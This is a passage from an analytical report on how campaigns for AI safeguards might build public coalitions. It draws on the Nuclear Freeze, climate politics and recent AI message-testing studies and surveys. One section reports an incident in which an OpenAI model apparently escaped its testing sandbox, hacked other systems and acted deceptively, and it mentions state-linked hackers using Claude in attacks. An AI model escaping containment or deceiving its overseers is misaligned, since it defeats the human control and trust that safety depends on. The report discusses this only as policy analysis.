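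Both had helped start the Apollo Alliance, a coalition of unions, environmental groups and businesses named after the Moon programme. It proposed spending $300 billion over ten years and promised three million jobs, so it had both a positive vision and a specific demand. In 2011 it merged into the BlueGreen Alliance, which the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club had founded in 2006. The Laborers' International Union left the BlueGreen Alliance in 2012 because some of the union's partners there opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which would have given work to the union's members. The promise of jobs had helped bring unions and environmentalists together, but it did not resolve what to do about jobs that depended on oil.

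The new approach did not produce a climate law quickly either. In 2009 the House narrowly passed a bill to limit emissions and let companies trade permits, but the Senate never voted on it. The political scientist Theda Skocpol concluded in 2013 that the bill's supporters had relied too much on bargaining between environmental groups and businesses in Washington, and had no broad network of local organisations to push for it. The Freeze had many local chapters and still failed in the Senate, so such a network might not have been enough.

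The Green New Deal of 2019 was a more ambitious attempt. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Edward Markey, who had introduced the House freeze resolution in 1982, proposed a huge programme of public investment to cut emissions and guarantee jobs. In December 2018, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities had described the idea to registered voters, mentioning its promise of jobs but not its sponsors. Support was 81% overall and 64% among Republicans, though most voters had never heard of it. By April 2019, after months of partisan argument and hostile coverage, Republicans knew who had proposed the plan, and their support had fallen to 44% even though the description was just as hopeful.

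### Did the hopeful framing narrow the partisan gap?

The partisan split began before the turn to jobs. In 1997, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Democrats who called climate change a major threat to the country rose from 58% in 2013 to 78% in 2022, while the Republican share rose only from 22% to 23%.

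The partisan gap on climate policy widened during the years when many campaigners were talking about jobs. Other campaigners continued to warn of disaster, and opponents attacked both messages, so this doesn't prove that the hopeful framing failed. The gap might have been wider without the talk of jobs. But national opinion shows no sign that promising benefits made climate policy less partisan.

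### Did benefits create defenders?

Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 hoped that spending would win the support for climate policy that messaging had not. The law was expected to spend about $370 billion on energy and climate over ten years, mostly through tax credits for wind and solar power, batteries, electric cars and the factories that make them. No Republican in Congress voted for it, but companies announced most of their new factories and projects in Republican districts, and supporters thought that local politicians would protect these investments.

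Eighteen House Republicans asked their party's leadership in August 2024 not to repeal the energy credits hastily, and 21 signed a similar letter in March 2025. But in July 2025 nearly all of the signers voted for President Trump's tax and spending law, which repealed many of the credits. It passed the House by 218 votes to 214, and would have failed if two more Republicans had voted against it.

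The new law ended the credits for electric cars that September and those for home solar panels and insulation at the end of the year. To qualify for credits, wind and solar farms had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027. Credits for batteries, nuclear power and much of manufacturing survived, with new restrictions. A few Republican senators had won softer deadlines for wind and solar and helped remove a proposed new tax on them. The benefits had therefore created defenders, but most were willing to bargain over details and not to break with their party.

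Part of the problem was that few voters knew what they stood to lose. In a Washington Post and University of Maryland poll a year after the law passed, about seven in ten Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Many of the credits went to companies, whose factories can take years to open. By contrast, when Republicans tried to repeal Barack Obama's health-care law in 2017, millions of people already had insurance through it, and the attempt failed in the Senate by one vote. Three years may have been too short for the climate law to build similar support.

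A campaign that promises benefits from AI safeguards could face greater difficulty because those benefits are harder to see. A family knows that it has health insurance, but a hospital patient is unlikely to notice that a safety test prevented an AI system from making a mistake.

### How far do these cases apply to AI?

When Forsberg proposed the freeze, people already knew what nuclear weapons could do, because the United States had destroyed two cities with them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that memories of Hiroshima and other bombed cities made *The Day After* easier to relate to than warnings about AI and extinction. It describes the film as a success with the public, but the surveys from 1983 mostly contradict this. If a film about a weapon people had seen used changed few minds, a film about losing control of AI would probably struggle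 to do better.

Ordinary Americans also didn't use nuclear missiles in their daily lives, so most of them would have given up nothing under a freeze. Most people now use AI, and many benefit from it at work, at school or when they are ill. A campaign to halt its development has to persuade people who may want the next model.

The Freeze's demand that both sides stop applies better to AI. People who oppose limits on American AI often warn that China would take the lead, just as Reagan warned about the Soviet Union. An agreement that binds both countries answers part of that objection. But the Freeze's critics turned to whether the Soviet Union would cheat and who was already ahead, and opponents of an AI agreement can raise the same questions about China.

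Climate change is a closer match on benefits, since nearly everyone who worries about it also benefits from using fossil fuels. Climate campaigners can offer solar panels as a substitute for coal plants, since both produce electricity. People who want AI safeguards can offer a tested model in place of an untested one, but anyone content with the untested one may see only a delay. Scientists can also measure rising temperatures and attribute some damage to them, while nobody has a comparable record of AI escaping human control.

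One reply is that AI incidents are now narrowing this difference, because campaigners can point to some harms that have already happened. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides connected with chatbots. That November, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations.

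These incidents support some warnings more than others. A teenager's death is a strong argument for rules on chatbots, but it is not evidence that AI could wipe out humanity. The hacking is closer to the fears of people focused on extinction, although humans chose the targets. Searches also measure attention, which may not lead to action. Even after Chernobyl, a far larger disaster than either incident, Dutch campaigners drew only a few dozen people to their rallies.

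## Which messages about AI move the public?

Researchers have also tested messages about AI directly, so campaigners do not have to rely on comparisons with missiles or coal plants. Most of these tests measured opinion or willingness to act. The researchers did not ask any organisation to join a coalition, or follow a coalition to see whether it lasted.

### What voters already agree with

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute is a think tank that favours regulation, so it has a stake in the answers. It recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join. For the most part, it asked them to choose between two policies and also presented the strongest objections.

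| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Data centres with AI rules, or a ban on local data centres | 47% | 38% |

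The same voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI, lasting until research proved such systems safe, by nearly four to one when the alternative was no regulation, but rejected it by about three to one when the alternative was mandatory standards. Almost any campaign could therefore cite one of these results in its favor.

The last two rows bear on whether opponents of data centres belong in a coalition for AI safety. Support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the alternative came with AI rules. Those rules covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and retraining for workers, but not water, noise or electricity bills. Some opposition to data centres may therefore be opposition to unregulated AI. But people often choose a compromise when a survey offers one, and few voters in a national sample live near a proposed site.

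Agreement was higher still on keeping AI under control. In the survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control was serious and that Congress should make sure somebody addressed it. Democrats and Republicans were five points apart on both. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support national security measures such as export controls (72% to 61%), and less likely to support coordinating standards with allies (49% to 55%).

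People answered the questions about control by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible. Respondents also give up nothing by supporting an off switch. Support was lower, at 59%, for a more concrete measure, federal testing of the most capable models for national-security risks.

So a campaign for AI safeguards starts with most voters agreeing with it, though not necessarily willing to work for it. The Nuclear Freeze campaign was in a similar position in 1983, when it had 72% support but relatively few volunteers.

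### Which harms make people willing to act?

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial to find out what would turn concern about AI into action. The trial involved 3,467 British adults and used arguments about 11 harms. According to the Lab's summary in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), environmental damage ranked first for willingness to act and extinction ranked last. Job losses ranked well below environmental damage, although people mention them most often without prompting.

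*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, gives four of the scores on the Lab's index. The environment scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each argument relative to the strongest one. If so, the extinction argument's 14 would mean that it raised willingness to act 14% as much as the environmental argument did, not that 14% of people were willing to act. The scores would be the same whether the environmental and extinction arguments raised willingness by 5 and 0.7 points or by 50 and 7. A campaigner can use such an index to rank arguments, but not to predict how many extra volunteers the best one would bring in.

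More than a quarter of participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But that figure covers everyone in the trial, so it is not evidence that people who read about water and electricity signed more often than people who read about extinction. If the Lab divided participants evenly, about 315 people read each argument, and two signing rates near a quarter would have to differ by about seven percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For the same reason, the order of arguments in the middle of the ranking is probably less reliable than the gap between the top and bottom.

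Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. This agrees with the earlier research on protest, but the Lab assigned people to arguments and not to emotions, so the association may exist because people who were already inclined to act get angry more easily.

The Lab has a stake in how campaigners use its work. In its pitch to donors on the website Manifund, it said it wanted to give AI safety campaigners evidence they could use immediately. It also listed the Climate Emergency Fund as a recent funder. According to the Lab's article, that fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. A climate funder would welcome a result that puts the environment first. But the Lab registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards, and many of the AI safety campaigners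 it hoped to advise would have preferred the extinction message to do better.

Trippenbach and colleagues found a different ranking in the United States. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to involve the public in AI policy. The others work for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and the campaign agency Blue State. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

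Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would lead people to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message that people picked as most compelling about as often as least compelling scored around zero.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children did about equally well, so campaigners can probably use that theme without perfect wording. Results for the mental-health messages varied much more, mainly because people disliked one that told a story about an AI therapist. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

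Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Such weapons could also kill millions of people, so the public does not seem to reject every warning of catastrophe. People may find it easier to imagine a terrorist with a virus than a machine nobody can control, although Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about world events helped the weapons messages.

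| Harm | American test, October 2025 | British trial, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | First (100) |
| Jobs | First | 58 |
| Children | Second | No separate argument |
| Relationships | No separate theme | 38 |
| Extinction | Last | Last (14) |

The two rankings conflict less than they seem to. The environment could not win the American test, which had no message about it, and the British trial had no separate argument about children. Among the topics both tests covered, extinction ranked last in each, below jobs.

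The methods may also favour different messages. The American respondents compared four messages side by side, so one always won, even if none would have led the respondent to act. The British trial measured how willing people were to act after they had spent time reading about a harm. An argument that told them something new could do well in that trial, while they might easily recognise a familiar argument as important without changing what they would do.

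That could explain why jobs did worse in Britain, where the worry is familiar. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. The American focus groups suggest another reason. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Unlike opponents of a data centre, people who fear losing their jobs in three years also have nobody in particular to confront.

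The order also depends on which outcome researchers measure. *Transformer's Scream if you want to move slower!*, a report on the February march in London, cites another Social Change Lab finding that autonomous weapons did more than any other harm to make the public see AI as a threat. People may well find an armed drone more threatening than a data centre, but they can act against the data centre by objecting at a local planning meeting.

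Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for the people most likely to respond, sorting the public into 20 groups based on answers from about 10,000 people in five countries. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", uses AI a great deal and trusts it more than most people do, but is also acutely worried about its risks and protests more than average. A campaign that treats keen users of AI as opponents could put off some of its best recruits. But the researchers singled out this group partly because its members were already inclined to act, so that inclination is not a separate finding.

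All of these tests concern the general public, and a message that does badly there may still work in a private meeting. According to the LessWrong essay, ControlAI, a small campaign group, used warnings about catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures. Legislators who believe the warning have more reason to act than voters do, because they can propose laws.

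### The risk of choosing the winning message

Groups that pick their arguments by testing them can also look insincere. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng (2026), a computer scientist who teaches AI and invests in AI companies, attacked organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. Ng said he respected people who sincerely fear extinction, but accused others of promoting whichever concern seemed likely to sway the public at the time. Ng also argued that people overestimate the environmental damage data centres do.

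Ng has an obvious interest in faster AI development, and all large campaigns test their messages, including those that promote AI. But a group whose staff worry mainly about extinction will find Ng's criticism hard to answer if its leaflets are only about water. The group could instead work with an environmental organisation that has worried about water for years, so that each makes the argument it believes in.

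### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

People who work on problems such as biased hiring software often object that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its present harms or about its benefits.

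*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes that the headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. SciTechDaily reports that people took immediate problems, such as bias and misinformation, more seriously than distant threats to humanity's survival.

This is encouraging for a coalition that wants to include people with both concerns, because one worry did not replace the other. But the experiments measured the opinions of individuals, who can easily add another worry. Editors and legislators can take up fewer issues. If a committee spends its only hearing of the year on superintelligence, it cannot use that hearing to question companies about hiring software, and a survey of the public would not detect the loss.

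Trippenbach and colleagues argue that extinction messages perform poorly because people avoid thinking about death, struggle to grasp exponential growth, and find it hard to relate to a danger unconnected to their own lives. The experiments also complicate this explanation. Headlines about catastrophe affected people's concern, which they should not have done if most people simply shut out such warnings. A more modest version of the explanation may still be right, in which people accept the warning but do not feel that it gives them anything to do. The American message test cannot settle this, because it compared the popularity of messages and measured none of the three obstacles.

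The LessWrong essay goes further and claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more talk of extinction. It cites the Seismic Foundation's survey in five countries as its source. If the claim were true, it would suggest that the warnings had failed badly or even put people off.

Seismic's own paper contradicts this claim. Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern about loss of control as steady, at around 60% in various polls, though they call the evidence on other attitudes to AI mixed. Their five-country survey took place in June 2025, and a single round of interviews cannot measure a change over two years. The claimed change may come from comparing the survey with an earlier poll that asked a different question. The steady figure is more credible, but it suggests that three years of prominent coverage of the warnings had not raised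 concern.

### A definition that makes AI less frightening

Some messages are meant to reduce fear of AI. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate social issues, wants the public to think about AI as a matter of social justice. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends that campaigners define AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, then add that it is not aware or conscious as humans are.

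The institute tested five definitions in a pilot survey of 250 people. Each person rated nine statements about AI, read one of the definitions and rated the statements again. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed, and the two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as a conscious being. Because everyone read a definition, there was no comparison group to show how much people's answers would have shifted without one.

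None of the nine statements was about whether AI might take over. The evidence on that point comes from the FrameWorks Institute, which held six discussion groups with 36 people in total and interviewed 50 people in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024. Some participants at first argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day rule human societies. They seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness, and began to talk about it as a technology that people can control.

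The larger experiments in the brief published in 2026 involved 7,867 American adults and ran from July 2022 to March 2023. They began before ChatGPT was released and ended when few people had used it for long, so the brief largely reflects what Americans thought about AI when it was much less familiar.

The recommended definition would cause trouble in a broad coalition. Campaigners against biased algorithms may be glad if it gets people to ask who chose the data instead of talking about robots taking over. For campaigners worried about extinction, the same definition makes the problem they want to solve sound like a misunderstanding. It is also poor reassurance, because a program doesn't need to be conscious to break into a computer or ignore an instruction to stop.

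Another explanation the institute tested would suit both sides better. When it told people how humans choose the data, write the programs and decide how to use the results, they became less likely to believe that AI can function without humans. The public tends to blame individuals who misuse AI and overlook the companies that build it. Explaining who makes the decisions can therefore give people someone to hold responsible, whether they worry about bias or loss of control.

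### How a real incident changed the argument

The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

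The first script tried to make catastrophe believable by citing warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, more details emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", a closed environment for testing software, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious calls this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. It appears to be the incident that Fortune (2026) links to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

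The second script replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers which had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, including to conservatives.

The comparison was not randomised, and the incident was not the only change. The new script replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Removing Musk, Altman and Amodei may have helped too, if conservatives distrusted the executives more than they doubted the danger. To isolate the effect of the incident, Engagious would have had to randomly assign people to two scripts that were identical except for that story.

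Even so, the result is plausible. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example, and Trippenbach and colleagues give this as one reason the public reacts strongly to suicides connected with chatbots. Until 2026, campaigners who warned about loss of control mostly had to use films or hypothetical cases. Both tests in which extinction came last took place before the incident, so extinction might do better in a new test.

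Engagious recommends a message in four steps. It starts with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covers the sandbox escape, future catastrophes and, finally, specific government measures. These measures include federal testing, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", and more say for citizens over data centres. The order makes sense, since a listener who already worries about children has some reason to trust the speaker on less familiar dangers. But the firm did not test another order, so we don't know whether starting with the sandbox escape would have worked as well.

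In the first round, participants supported the policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A coalition can therefore ask people to back independent testing without first persuading them that AI might kill everyone. The extinction argument may still matter when members decide how strict the testing should be, because someone who worries only about privacy might accept a law that requires only privacy checks.

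Conservatives accepted government action grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Some conservative men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China did not, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement. These are all doubts about the remedy, so describing the danger more vividly is unlikely to resolve them. The research on fear appeals suggests that the message would have to explain why the remedy would work.

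Engagious also tested a "techno-optimist" script, which did poorly. Participants did not believe its promises about health, long life, food production and the economy, or that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use. They also did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But the script was the opposition's case in a project designed to find a good argument for safeguards, so its writers had little incentive to make it persuasive. It also did not present a good future as something that safeguards would protect.

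### What one message can achieve

In most of these tests, people saw a message once and answered questions soon afterwards. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* examined such brief exposure on a larger scale, testing ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and the effects varied little between the parties. None increased donations to environmental causes.

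If AI messages work in the same way, the best one will change a few minds in every hundred and may not persuade anyone to give money or time. A three-point shift could decide a close referendum, but it would make little difference to a coalition that needs people to run meetings.

A message's effect on people's attitudes is also a poor guide to its effect on what they do. In experiments where AI chatbots tried to persuade people, the effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour, such as signing a petition.

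Effects may also fade. In one experiment, support for transgender rights rose immediately after people discussed the subject with an AI, but the gain had shrunk a week later. A campaign can repeat its message, and friends or local organisers can reinforce it. But opponents will repeat theirs too, as the Green New Deal's supporters discovered, and few message tests include an opposing reply as strong as a real one.

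Almost none of the research on AI messaging compares a threat, a positive vision and a combination of the two while keeping the policy demand the same. The British and American rankings compared one harm with another. Engagious compared a pro-safety script with an opposition script, but the two differed in policy as well as tone. These results can help a campaigner choose between warning about jobs and warning about extinction, but not decide whether to warn at all.

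A direct test of threat framing and positive vision would not be difficult. Researchers could write one demand, such as independent testing of powerful models, and randomly assign people to read it with a warning, with a description of a good future, with both or with neither. They could then invite everyone to a local meeting a month later and count how many came from each group. To learn about coalitions, they would have to send the four versions to organisations such as unions, churches and parents' groups, and record which ones agreed to work together and which were still doing so after a year.

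## What positive visions of AI exist, and do they win support for safeguards?

To run that test, researchers would first have to choose which good future to describe. People in the AI debate have proposed several, and someone who likes one may not care about the laws that go with another.

### Cures, defences and tools

The best-known vision is one of abundance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate how good AI could be. Amodei thought AI could fit the next fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, curing or preventing most diseases and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. Amodei also thought safety mattered because a disaster would prevent all of this. But the main policy the essay proposed was for democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, partly by restricting access to advanced chips.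 A reader could share Amodei's vision and still see no need for outside experts to test Anthropic's models.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in 2023 in response to Andreessen's manifesto. The "acc" comes from accelerationism, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as air filters, rapid vaccines and secure software. His aim is to keep people safe without giving one government or company power over everyone else. He mostly asks for money and engineering work, though in 2025 he also suggested making AI developers liable for harm and preparing a way to cut the world's AI computing power in an emergency.

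Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants much stricter limits. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argued that AI is most dangerous when it is highly intelligent, can do almost any task and acts on its own. Developers could leave out at least one of these qualities and still make excellent tools for scientists and doctors. To enforce this, Aguirre would cap the computing power behind any one model and make developers strictly liable for the riskiest systems. The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, has written scenarios of life in 2035 based on both tool AI and d/acc. These help readers imagine such a world but don't set out the laws it would need.

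Other proposals concern who will own AI and share in the profits. In 2021 Sam Altman suggested taxing large American companies partly in shares, which would go into a fund for every adult citizen. A year earlier, researchers at Oxford had proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. Swiss public universities released their own open AI model in 2025. Such plans could attract unions and others who worry about inequality, but sharing the profits fairly does not make a model safe. A fund that paid every citizen a dividend from AI companies might give voters a reason to oppose rules that reduced those companies' profits.

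### The Pro-Human declaration

The most ambitious attempt to build a coalition around a vision is the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The preamble contrasts a "race to replace" people with a "better path" on which controllable AI tools strengthen families, communities and self-government. It has 33 principles under five themes. The main commitments are:

- **Keeping humans in charge:** The declaration repeats the call in the institute's 2025 statement for a conditional ban on superintelligence. Powerful systems need an off switch, and highly autonomous ones need independent review before development.
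- **Avoiding concentration of power:** There should be no AI monopolies and no government bailouts for AI companies. The benefits of AI should be shared broadly.
- **Protecting the human experience:** Companies must not exploit children's emotional attachment to AI. They must test chatbots before release, for instance to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts, and label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work.
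- **Human agency and liberty:** AI systems should not become legal persons, and people should have power over their own data.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** Developers should be liable for defects. Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026), lists supporters from across American politics. Bannon, Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer campaigner and former presidential candidate Ralph Nader endorsed the declaration. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and the computer scientists Bengio and Stuart Russell also endorsed it. The organisations supporting it include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative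 Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America.

These organisations matter more than the famous names. Bannon, Beck and Rice had all signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, which offered much less of a vision, so the better path cannot be what first brought them together. But mostly individuals signed that statement, whereas a teachers' union or a church body can bring members, staff and meeting rooms. It may also have helped that, according to Hardin, the groups drafted the text in several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it, much as the Berlin organisers had circulated drafts of their leaflets.

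Endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is a fairly weak commitment, because signatories agree only with the "spirit" of its principles. The Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to control their own data, signed with a note that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". The list of organisations on the declaration's website includes a photographer's business and a travel website, and several names appear twice, so its length is a poor guide to how many groups would work for the cause.

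The vision is broad partly because it leaves hard questions open. The principle on sharing prosperity is a single sentence that mentions neither taxes nor ownership, so a free-market conservative and a socialist can both accept it. None of the 33 principles mentions electricity, water or data centres, although these had become the main complaints of the largest local movement against AI.

The declaration is only partly positive. Its preamble begins with the threat, and nine of its principles have titles that start with "No". Hardin also describes "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign of up to $8 million that asks people to defend something they already have.

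On 15 September 2026 the institute held an all-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026) describes it as an effort to get Congress to move faster. Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) reports that Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Bannon both called for stronger oversight, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. The headline of Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026) credits alarm, not a shared vision, with uniting the two men.

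The institute also polled 1,004 likely voters in February. Hardin reports that 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and the declaration's website reports 69% support for prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) explains that respondents chose between opposing statements, so the results depend heavily on how attractive the other statement was. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, a temporary ban on more powerful AI won or lost depending on the alternative offered. The February poll measured opinion on individual principles and didn't test whether reading about the better path increased support for them.

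### What a vision could do for a coalition

One argument for a positive vision is that people need to know what they are working towards. A campaign against superintelligence can tell a teacher what to oppose, but the teacher may also want to know what a good school with AI would look like. The experiments on utopian thinking offer some support, since imagining a better society strengthened people's intentions to change their own.

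A positive vision may also help campaigners who are accused of opposing technology. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition by an international campaign group, acknowledges that many people call themselves "anti-AI" and offers them a better path. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, made a similar point to reporters at the launch, speaking of AI's "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish" (AFP, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, 2026). Such messages could help recruit the keen AI users whom Trippenbach and colleagues identified as likely campaigners, but they are unlikely to silence determined opponents. Dawn (2026) noted at the time of the launch that prominent people in Silicon Valley and the White House described the institute's work as "doomerism" that would help China.

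The third benefit would come after an emergency has passed. Many antiwar activists stopped participating when the politicians they opposed left office. If a coalition exists only to stop one bill or one model, its members have no joint work left after they win or lose, but they can keep working together if they also want people to control their data or AI to support family life.

This argument has little direct evidence behind it in the AI debate, because the organisations are so new. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body that Aguirre co-founded, has more than fifty member organisations, a chief executive and standing groups on subjects such as policy and the design of AI systems. If it is still active in five years, both its vision and its paid staff may deserve some credit.

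### How industry and advocates talk

Daniel Stone, who worked with researchers at the University of Cambridge, thinks advocates for safer AI are losing the argument partly because they do not describe success. In *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), Stone analysed the metaphors in 300,000 words about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. The speakers included politicians, civil servants, company representatives, academics, advocates and members of the public.

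People from industry very consistently used the metaphor of a race. A race has a prize that everyone wants, and the public's part is to cheer for its own champion. Rules make sure the winner competes fairly, but nobody asks whether the race should take place. In one of Stone's examples, Amodei told American senators that testing should happen at "regular checkpoints" as companies race to be first. Even a request for safeguards can therefore reinforce the assumption that the race will continue.

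Advocates and academics used many metaphors, and often spoke of war. A war requires an enemy and some idea of victory, but Stone found that advocates did not agree on who the enemy was and rarely described what winning would mean. Stone argues that listeners then supply both themselves. Most do not consider technology executives wicked enough to fight a war against, so they choose a foreign power such as China as the enemy and decide they want their own country's companies to win. If that is right, warning people without describing a goal could increase support for the industry the warning was meant to restrain.

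The study is better evidence about what the speakers said than about how it affected anyone. Stone inferred the public's reactions from social media comments on the proceedings. People who post such comments are unusual, and some may have worried about China before they heard any advocate. Stone cites an experiment to show that metaphors influence judgement. In it, people who read a description of crime as a beast favoured tougher policing more than those who read a description of it as a virus. But in a 2014 follow-up, Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect.

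Stone also says that when campaigners use the language of war without defining success, support fades after 12 to 16 months and concern falls below its starting point. Stone bases this claim on unnamed climate research. Among American Democrats, at least, concern about climate change rose over a decade of frequent warnings.

The Pro-Human declaration does much of what Stone recommends. It keeps the metaphor of a race but makes the finishing line the replacement of human beings. It also describes a fork in the road, explains where each path leads and names the companies as responsible. Nobody has published a test of whether this version persuades people better than the mixed metaphors Stone criticised.

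### When praise for AI weakens support for rules

Describing AI's benefits may make people less interested in restraining it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested positive and negative messages on 2,142 Americans, randomly assigning each person to read one of four short texts or nothing.

The positive texts said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative texts warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half of the texts cited a scientist and half a news article. Everyone then answered on scales from −100 to 100, and the source cited made little difference to the answers. The table shows how each group's answers differed from those of the people who read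 nothing.

| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |

Support for regulation was slightly lower among people who read the positive message and slightly higher among those who read the negative one. People who read nothing averaged about 42 on support for stricter rules. Readers of the positive message averaged 4.2 points less, so they were still in favour on average. That difference could be due to chance, since a fall at least that large would turn up in about 7% of such experiments even if the message had no effect. The equivalent figure for the increase after the negative message is about 3%,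 so the evidence that the negative message raised support is somewhat stronger than the evidence that the positive message lowered it.

The two messages differed in topic as well as tone, since the positive one was about buildings and the negative one was about AI in general. That may explain why the positive message greatly raised support for subsidies for heating and cooling in buildings but did little to improve people's view of AI's effect on humanity. The rules were environmental, so people might respond differently if asked about testing models for dangerous abilities.

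Still, there is good reason to expect praise for AI to weaken the demand for safeguards. People who like a technology tend to assume it is both useful and safe. In a 2000 study, Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people who learned about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power often judged it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. A campaigner who begins with "AI could cure cancer" may leave listeners less worried about AI before mentioning testing.

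The promise of benefits also makes delay look harmful. If the next model could find a drug that saves thousands of lives a year, then six months of extra testing appears to cause preventable deaths. Accelerationists make this argument. Praise for AI may also lead people to support policies other than safeguards. In the experiment, the largest effect on policy views was an increase in support for subsidies, so readers did want the government to act, but by promoting the technology.

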